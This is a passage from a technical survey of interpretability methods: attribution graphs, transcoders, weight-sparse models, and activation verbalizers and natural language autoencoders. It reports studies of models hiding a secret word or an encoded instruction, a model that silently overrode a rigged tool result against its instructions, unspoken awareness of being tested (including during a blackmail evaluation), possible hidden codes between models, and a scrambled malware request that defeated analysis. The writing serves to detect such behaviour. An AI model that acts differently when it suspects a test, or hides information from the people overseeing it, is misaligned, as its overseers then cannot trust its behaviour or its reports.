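The estimate is poor when the effect isn't proportional to the size of the change. Integrated gradients deal with the same problem in input attribution, so researchers often combine the two methods by averaging the gradient over several points between the prompts.

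### How well circuit-finding methods work

MIB is a benchmark for such methods. It keeps the links in a proposed circuit, patches all the others with activations from a second prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* is the difference between the two answers' scores. In the example, *m* is 3 for the whole model and −3 when the researcher patches everything. A circuit with an *m* of 2.4 therefore has a faithfulness of 5.4 / 6 = 0.9.

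Mueller and colleagues calculate this for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the links to all of them, and average the distance from 1, so a perfect method would score 0. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on 11 combinations of task and model. Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall, with scores from 0.00 to 0.22, the worst being for hard school science questions on Llama 3.1 8B.

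These scores are less impressive than they look because the average gives little weight to small circuits, which are the ones a person could read. If every circuit with less than 2 per cent of the links failed completely, the score would rise by only about 0.02.

Exact patching was not always better than the estimates. On the task with Mary and John, it scored 0.02 for the small model GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen 2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. Exact patching also measures each link separately, while a circuit leaves out many at once. If two heads do the same job, removing one may change nothing, even when removing both may break the model.

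They also trained a model to contain a known circuit and checked which links each method found. The best AUROC was 0.81, and the method that did best overall got 0.71. Exact patching got 0.28, worse than guessing. Current methods can therefore help narrow a search, but researchers can't assume that the methods have found exactly the right links.

Later entries improved some of the scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team averaged the results of several methods and another discarded links whose effect changed from helpful to harmful between samples. On multiple-choice questions, averaging improved the best score for Qwen 2.5 from 0.05 to 0.04. But on the same task with Llama 3.1 8B, the team that discarded unstable links scored 0.45, much worse than ordinary attribution patching, which scored 0.09.

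Even a correct circuit of this kind may not explain much. It can show that an answer depends on the fifth block of neurons, but not which of that block's many unrelated functions is involved.

### Replacing neurons with features

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build circuits out of features instead. Sparse autoencoders aren't ideal for this. They can split the activations on either side of a block of neurons into features, but they don't show how the block turns one set of features into the other.

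A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to do the block's job. An autoencoder copies an activation, whereas a transcoder takes the input to a block of neurons and predicts the block's output:

feature strengths = threshold(*E* × input to the neurons)

predicted output = *D* × feature strengths

The threshold function sets low values to zero. Training penalises both inaccurate predictions and the use of many features, as it does for an autoencoder. *DifFRACT* (2026) found that transcoders in an image-generating model were as accurate as autoencoders with the same number of active features, or slightly more accurate. At least in that model, transcoders therefore made it possible to trace effects from feature to feature without losing accuracy.

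Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of the neurons at that layer and every later one. This shortens explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features that activated one another in turn, while the cross-layer version used only features in the first layer. But if the original model strengthens the concept in several steps, the shorter path hides those steps.

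For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average token. Its normalised prediction error was still 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced all the neurons in a smaller, 18-layer model with transcoder features. The modified model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or very confident.

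### Building the graph

That isn't close enough to explain the original model, so the researchers correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They add back the difference between the neurons' real output and the transcoder's prediction as an error term. They also keep the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run.

The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This doesn't show that the features are right, because the error terms would make the outputs match even if the transcoder had learned nothing.

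With so much held constant, the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

effect of *s* on *t* = strength of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 2. If a "state" feature adds 0.6 and an error term subtracts 0.3, the total input to "Texas" is 2.3, and "Texas" activates if that total is above its threshold. An attribution graph contains all these effects, from the tokens of the prompt through the active features to the possible next tokens. Error terms have outgoing links but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error term ends there.

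Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. To shorten the graph, the researchers ignore the signs of the effects and convert the links into each feature to shares that add up to 1. They then multiply the shares along each path. If "Dallas" supplies 60 per cent of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies half of the input to "say Austin", then this path gives "Dallas" an influence of 30 per cent. A direct link worth 10 per cent would raise its influence to 40. For a table of shares *A*, the sum over paths of every length is

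influence = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. The researchers keep the features and links with the most influence on the answer. Their usual setting cuts the number of features by a factor of about ten and loses about 20 per cent of the explanation.

They then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried worked well enough. Other researchers can build these graphs with open software such as *CLT-Forge* (2026), but the work still takes human judgement. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to models that also process images, relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph.

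The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test the graph on the original model. The researchers suppress a group of features, usually by reversing the sign of their strengths, and check whether other features and the answer change as the graph predicts. Across pairs of features, predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers. In the case studies, the researchers tried interventions at several depths and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes those tests more lenient.

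### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The Dallas experiment described earlier comes from this paper. The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both paths lead to "say Austin".

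The researchers tested a separate prediction for each path by suppressing its features. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the group that promotes capitals but left the "Texas" features mostly unchanged. When the researchers suppressed that group directly, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

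To make the model answer "Sacramento", the researchers swapped in "California" features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, but some needed much stronger activations. The researchers suspect that the features used in those swaps fit less naturally into the circuit.

The graph also contains a link from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas", so the model seems to combine two-step recall with a learned association between the cities. The swap alone wouldn't have revealed this, because a strong enough "California" signal could outweigh that link.

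### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" shows the steps within the two paths described earlier. On the path for the rough size, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers activate one for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", which activates a feature for sums near 92. On the path for the last digit, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates features for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

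The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in an addition table. A feature can't recognise a sum directly from the two numbers because of the way it combines them. Before the threshold, its input is one amount for the first number plus another for the second. For any such feature,

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

because both sides add up the same four amounts. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both exceed the threshold, then at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must exceed it too. A feature for "the sum is 5" would therefore also activate for a sum of 4 or 6. The model needs an intermediate step, and the table entries provide it.

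When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98, which is what it would get by adding 9 to 9 and keeping the correct tens digit. When they suppressed the features for a last digit of 9, it answered 91, which doesn't fit the same pattern because 6 plus 6 ends in 2. The interventions confirm that the paths are largely separate, but the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact numbers.

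The graph also helped explain some puzzling activations. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a list of academic references, just before Claude predicted the year for volume 36 of the journal Polymer. Claude was using the same addition table to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, and get 1995, although this sum didn't appear in the text. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

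Claude explained this sum using the schoolbook method. That explanation is partly right, because the model does combine 6 and 9 to find the last digit, but the graph contains no carried 1 and no separate addition of the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also made a graph for the conversation in which they asked for the explanation, and found the same features as for the short prompt. So the question hadn't made the model switch to the schoolbook method.

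MIB includes a more direct test for a carried 1, on different models. Mueller and colleagues looked for a part of the activations that represents the carry and replaced it with the same part from another sum. For example, 17 + 25 involves a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't, so copying the carry from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. In their best results, the model gave the predicted answer in 65 per cent of trials with Llama 3.1 8B and 44 per cent with Gemma 2 2B. The same kind of test on easy science questions, replacing the part that represents the chosen answer, reached 100 per cent in Llama. These models may use something like a carry some of the time, but the schoolbook method doesn't describe them well either.

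### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even in those the researchers say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The method's biggest omission is attention, because it takes the attention weights as given. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". But it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also came after "Aunt". Researchers had already explained this behaviour in simpler models by studying attention heads, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards in this case.

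The same problem affects multiple-choice questions. When the model answers "B" to a question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model copied the letter next to 1945, but not how it identified 1945 as the right answer.

Error terms can hide just as much. The researchers gave Claude a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't tell what triggered the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably included little text like this. This gap is a serious limitation for safety work, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often use strange prompts.

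A graph also shows only active features, although a model can give an answer because a feature is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that signal it can't answer, which are active by default and suppressed by familiar names. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher may need to know why those features were off. Lindsey and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but they had to suspect a similar mechanism before they could look for it.

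The features may be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. This makes it hard to tell whether a circuit from one prompt applies to others.

Lindsey and colleagues think the method might catch a safety problem by luck, but that failing to find one would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

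### Training models with few connections

Attribution graphs explain a stand-in for the original model, which was not designed to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained simpler models. After each update, they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few of the numbers in the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread a concept across many of them.

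They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task, so the model needed those parts.

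The complete circuit for closing a string has nine connections. In the first block of neurons, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The model then writes the matching mark.

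The researchers used a second circuit to predict a mistake. To detect whether it is inside a nested list, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, the same as one open bracket among ten. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the full model did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description of a circuit, because the prediction could have turned out to be wrong.

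Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues expect sparse models will never match the efficiency of ordinary ones, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Explaining the circuits also takes time. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. The parts of the bracket circuit have hundreds of other connections, and the researchers doubt anyone could have traced it without knowing the task in advance.

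Sparse models might still help explain ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with an ordinary one, using small networks called bridges to translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. A second test, on colons in Python code, showed a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, so these results are preliminary.

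A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models.

### Sending answers through labelled concepts

Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, is much larger, with 8 billion weights. It is also a diffusion model, so it learns to fill in missing tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they placed a layer of concepts between the transformer and the final table that scores each token. The score is then an exact sum:

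score of a token = contributions of labelled concepts + contribution of everything else

If "Austin" scores 5, with 3 from "Texas", 1 from "government" and 1 from the unlabelled part, removing "Texas" at that layer would lower the score to 2. Researchers can calculate this effect exactly, whereas they would have to estimate it for an ordinary model.

To get the labels, Guide Labs built a program that extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. It then labelled passages totalling over a trillion tokens. The concept layer makes up 4 per cent of the model's weights.

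The developer reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models. Those models used between two and 16 times as much computation in training, which could explain some or all of the gap, so the scores don't directly measure how much the concept layer reduces performance. Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison by training a series of smaller models with and without the layer. They found that it made the models slightly worse, and that this effect didn't grow as they increased the computation a thousandfold.

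It is harder to establish whether the labels are faithful. Madsen and colleagues report that larger models predict the labelled concepts more accurately, match them more closely to their human meanings and rely less on the unlabelled part for their answers. These results are encouraging, but an exact sum guarantees only the size of each contribution. Because the labels apply to whole passages, a concept called "law" could partly track the formal style of legal documents, just as a probe can learn something that only occurs alongside its target. Users can test a label by steering the model with it.

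The concept layer also comes after nearly all of the computation. It could show that "Texas" raised the score of "Austin", and Steerling-8B can separately identify "Dallas" as an important word in the prompt. But the steps from "Dallas" to "Texas" would take place earlier, in the transformer, and a researcher would still need patching or an attribution graph to follow them.

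## Programs that describe activations in sentences

Attribution graphs take a lot of work to interpret, and the J-lens gives only single words. An activation verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activation in ordinary sentences that anyone can read. But it can write a fluent description even if it has extracted very little from the activation.

### From asking to training

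The simplest verbalizers need no training. Patchscopes, a method from 2024, gives a model the prompt "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces the activation at the question mark with one from another text. Because the prompt repeats each item after an arrow, the model should write whatever the new activation represents. But the model has never processed an activation from a middle layer in this position, and Barez and colleagues warn that its answer may distort or lose important parts of the activation's content.

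A small amount of training makes a large difference. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, took activations from prompts about nearly 50,000 Wikipedia topics, inserted them into a new prompt and had the same model describe them. The description matched the right topic best in about 1 per cent of cases. They then trained a formula that adjusts each activation before insertion, and left the model itself unchanged:

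adjusted activation = *W* × activation + *b*

On topics it had not seen in training, the score rose to 94 per cent. In similar formulas trained on sparse autoencoder features, the constant *b* alone accounted for about 85 per cent of the improvement in the model's prediction error. Since *b* is the same for every activation, it can't contain information about any particular one. Much of the training therefore seems to teach the model what a description should look like, so a well-written description is weak evidence that the model has read the activation correctly.

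LatentQA, which Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model, the verbalizer, to answer questions about activations. In one training example, the researchers instruct a model to evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris in its next reply, then save its activations. They pair the activations with a question about how the assistant crafts its replies, and with the answer that it highlights a sense of self-assured victory. The verbalizer learns to produce the answer from the activations and the question. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and weights, but other teams have built on LatentQA's training data.

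In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) widened the training to about a million examples of three tasks. In the first, the oracle answers questions about a model's instructions, as in LatentQA. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, it gets the activations for up to 20 tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. The third task needs no labels, so the researchers can make examples from any text.

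The activations go into the oracle near the start of the network, at placeholder tokens in its prompt. If *h* is the oracle's own activation there and *v* is the one to insert, then

new *h* = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

Suppose *h* has a length of 10 and *v* is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. The formula adds (6, 8), which also has a length of 10. An activation from any layer therefore has the same relative strength when it enters the oracle.

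Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models with hidden information. Each of 20 "Taboo" models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's inner workings. On models that followed a hidden, encoded instruction, it scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind on three of four tests.

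These results are good for a tool that takes a single question, but 21 per cent still means most answers were wrong. The oracle's answers also come without warnings, because nobody trained it to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved the training in four ways, which made oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

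### Rebuilding the activation from its description

An oracle needs training examples with known answers, and its user has to know what to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that avoids both requirements. It uses two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from the description alone. If the prediction is close to the original, the description must have contained much of the activation's information.

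Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, and the activation takes the place of one token's initial vector in that prompt. It then writes four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in all. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear formula converts its activation at the last token into the estimate *ĥ*. The two models train together to reduce

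loss = average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²

The researchers scale all activations to length 1 and report the fraction of variance explained, which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − mean|²)

Suppose the only activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each to the mean is 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.6, 0.4) for the first and (0.4, 0.6) for the second, each squared error is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so the variance explained is 1 − 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.36. If it returns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), each squared error falls to 0.18 and the variance explained rises to 0.64. A reconstructor that ignored the descriptions and always returned the mean would explain none of the variance.

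Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers therefore cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a summary of the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this training, the reconstructions typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

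The rest of the training uses reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes descriptions, the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one, and training makes the descriptions with smaller errors more probable. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. For Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the fraction of variance explained reached 0.6 to 0.8. It grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the number of steps added about the same amount.

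The loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true. In early runs without the summaries, the text sometimes turned into gibberish while the variance explained kept rising. The readable style comes from the summaries and from a penalty for drifting too far from that style during reinforcement learning. But the summaries are Claude's guesses about what a language model would be "thinking about", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they introduce unknown biases.

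### Three cases from Claude Opus 4.6

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Opus 4.6 continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description of its activations at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times. The description also included text that wasn't in the prompt, such as a sentence about wearing a white jacket.

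To test whether the model was planning the rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other to get a direction, and added that direction to the model's activation at the line break. With strong enough steering, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

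The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd one. It almost always wrote an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and steering with a random direction had less effect. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

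Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that this experiment links the activation to the model's choice, but they object to describing the edit as changing a belief about the reward. A representation of the task's instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, would respond to the steering in the same way.

In the second case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report tool results accurately. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then returned to that answer.

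The researchers checked this explanation with an attribution graph. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was reading the problem. An "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output also influenced the answer, but less strongly. The descriptions also referred to deception, though only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. This conclusion has less support than the explanation, because the graph shows which number had more influence, and a plan could have been present earlier without appearing in the descriptions.

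The third case led researchers to a cause in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the first plausible hint of Russian. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In four more conversations, where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the descriptions also mentioned the eventual language long before the reply and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

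The model seemed fixated on what the user's native language "really" was. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language, and they later found such examples. The case also shows why a description can be more useful than an answer. Nobody would have thought to ask an oracle whether the model took this user for a Russian speaker, and if someone had, the oracle might have answered yes just because the idea was plausible.

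### Hidden codes and false claims

Because the reconstructor learns alongside the verbalizer, the two could develop a private code in which certain word choices or an unusual order of sentences carry information that a human reader would miss. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes should disrupt a code that depends on exact wording or order, but the variance explained fell only slightly, and the gap between the original and altered descriptions did not grow during training. The variance explained fell more when they condensed a description to two or three sentences, but condensing also removes ordinary information.

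False claims are a bigger problem. The researchers had Haiku 4.5 pick out and check the descriptions' claims about the input text, and a substantial share were false. This share stayed roughly flat during training, while the writing got worse. Claims about themes were more often correct than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description might identify the subject correctly but cite a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Most of the false claims were related to the text.

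When the researchers ran the method on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description also usually increased the reconstructor's error more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to tell whether a particular claim was true.

All these results concern claims about the text, which a reader can check by reading it. Nobody has measured how often descriptions are wrong about what a model is planning or suspects, and that error rate could be quite different. Even the checks on the text depend on another language model, which sometimes makes mistakes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) avoids this by building stories and marketplace scenes from templates, so the researchers know exactly what information each activation can contain.

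Training can also target false claims directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a program to describe activations from Qwen3-8B, an open model. Rewarding claims that a judge could verify and penalising false ones in the last 50 rounds of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Doing this throughout training made them vague and heavily hedged, presumably because vague claims are less likely to be false.

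More training doesn't always make the descriptions more useful. In Anthropic's tests, they became more informative as the variance explained rose, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 per cent. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests improved over the first 100 rounds, but scores on two then fell even as the reconstructions kept improving. One of these tests involved finding a plausible method behind a mathematical answer, and the other involved identifying the period in which a book was written. Training favours whatever helps to rebuild the activation, so it can remove details that an investigator needs but that aren't needed for the reconstruction.

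### Measuring unspoken suspicion

In one response to the blackmail test described earlier, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it might be in a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from the model's side of each conversation. Another model then checked the descriptions for references to a test or benchmark, and a single reference was enough to flag the whole conversation.

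Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect its suspicion and checked whether the measurements changed too. They first compared 16 evaluations with real use. The method flagged more than 5 per cent of conversations in ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those the model never expressed suspicion in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, 16 per cent for a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1 per cent for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

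They then steered the model with a direction associated with being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction increased the number of flagged conversations and subtracting it reduced the number. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were within the margin of error.

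The percentages don't measure how confident the model is that it is in a test, and they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If one description in 1,000 referred to a test by mistake, sampling 50 tokens would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of conversations. The descriptions can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, suspicion appeared more often in the model's writing than in the descriptions. Fifty tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss a short remark, but the researchers can't yet explain why descriptions of tokens right next to such remarks didn't mention a test either.

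Šekrst and Geld argue that the three experiments show only that some internal state differs between tests and real use. A state that represents artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark could change in the same way. This explanation fits the steering experiment less well, because the direction came from comparing two matched prompts, only one of which included a statement that the model was being tested. The direction might still represent testing as a topic rather than a belief about the present situation.

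Researchers can ask an oracle whether a model thought it was in a test. Asking the model itself afterwards would be simpler, but it can then reconsider the whole conversation and may not answer honestly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", with the two options in both orders in case the oracle tends to choose the last one. Such precautions matter because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes to a question's wording could shift their own oracles' scores by about 10 per cent.

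### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

If an activation contains enough information about the input text, a verbalizer could recover the text and answer using its own knowledge. The answer would then reveal little about the model under study, since the researcher already has the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this possibility on Patchscopes and LatentQA.

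Li and colleagues began with a standard test that asks for facts such as a country's currency. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, LatentQA averaged 64 per cent and Patchscopes 38. Llama also averaged 64 per cent when it got only the text and the question. With Ministral 8B, text alone scored 68 per cent and LatentQA 61. They then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answers based on these reconstructions were about as accurate as LatentQA's on most of the tasks. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has learned anything about the model's own knowledge.

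In a harder test, the researchers taught a model facts about invented people whom the verbalizer had never encountered. When the facts matched what one might guess from a person's name, LatentQA identified the right country 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the names, its accuracy fell to 3 per cent. Its answers then matched the unshuffled facts more often than the shuffled ones the model had been taught.

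They also reversed the experiment, teaching invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the model. The LatentQA verbalizer gave the invented answers 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question. A verbalizer that faithfully translated the activations would have scored zero. Some of the invented answers may have been lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers, but a guess from a memorised list doesn't come from the activations either.

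Later results answer part of the objection. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts, using oracles trained only on activations from the original models. The prompts contained a person's name but none of the facts, which were also absent from the oracles' training. On open models, the oracles averaged about 14 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for untrained verbalizers, so the improvement probably came from the activations. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracles averaged 35 per cent. But they missed most of what the models had learned, since the open models could answer more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions about these people when asked directly.

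The Taboo results need a similar check, because a verbalizer might infer the secret word from hints in a model's reply. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) includes a control in which every model must give the same neutral reply, so the reply can't reveal the word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the original model's activations from the Taboo model's, which should remove most of what both models represent about the text. Descriptions of the difference recovered the secret word for most of the models.

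Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language, using either the original text or descriptions of a few activations. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of 32 ways of asking, so they contained information that it could not reliably report from the text. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, but it doesn't fully rule out that the verbalizer recovered the text and had become better than Qwen at drawing conclusions from it.

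The results are less encouraging for questions about why a model did something. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 rounds, and none of their changes to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

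Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a description is informative, because text can identify an activation without describing it well, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its plot. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites results from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations, so the descriptions had lost potentially useful information.

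### Cost and coverage

Natural language autoencoders take a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning for a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. This raised the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for a 70-billion-weight model in 90 processor-hours on the newer H200.

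Running the finished verbalizer also takes a lot of computation, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. A verbalizer with 27 billion weights performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so it needs about 27 trillion to describe one activation. The probe described earlier for a model of that size needed about 377,000 operations per token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so investigators have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine.

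Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens. Averaging dilutes a concept that is present at only a few tokens, as it did with probe scores on long prompts, but keeps one that is present at every token at full strength while unrelated details tend to cancel out. In their tests, averaging made a Taboo model's secret word harder to find because the word appeared mostly at the start of the reply. Signs that Qwen had made something up were spread across the invented passage, so averaging made them easier to find until the averaging window became longer than the passage.

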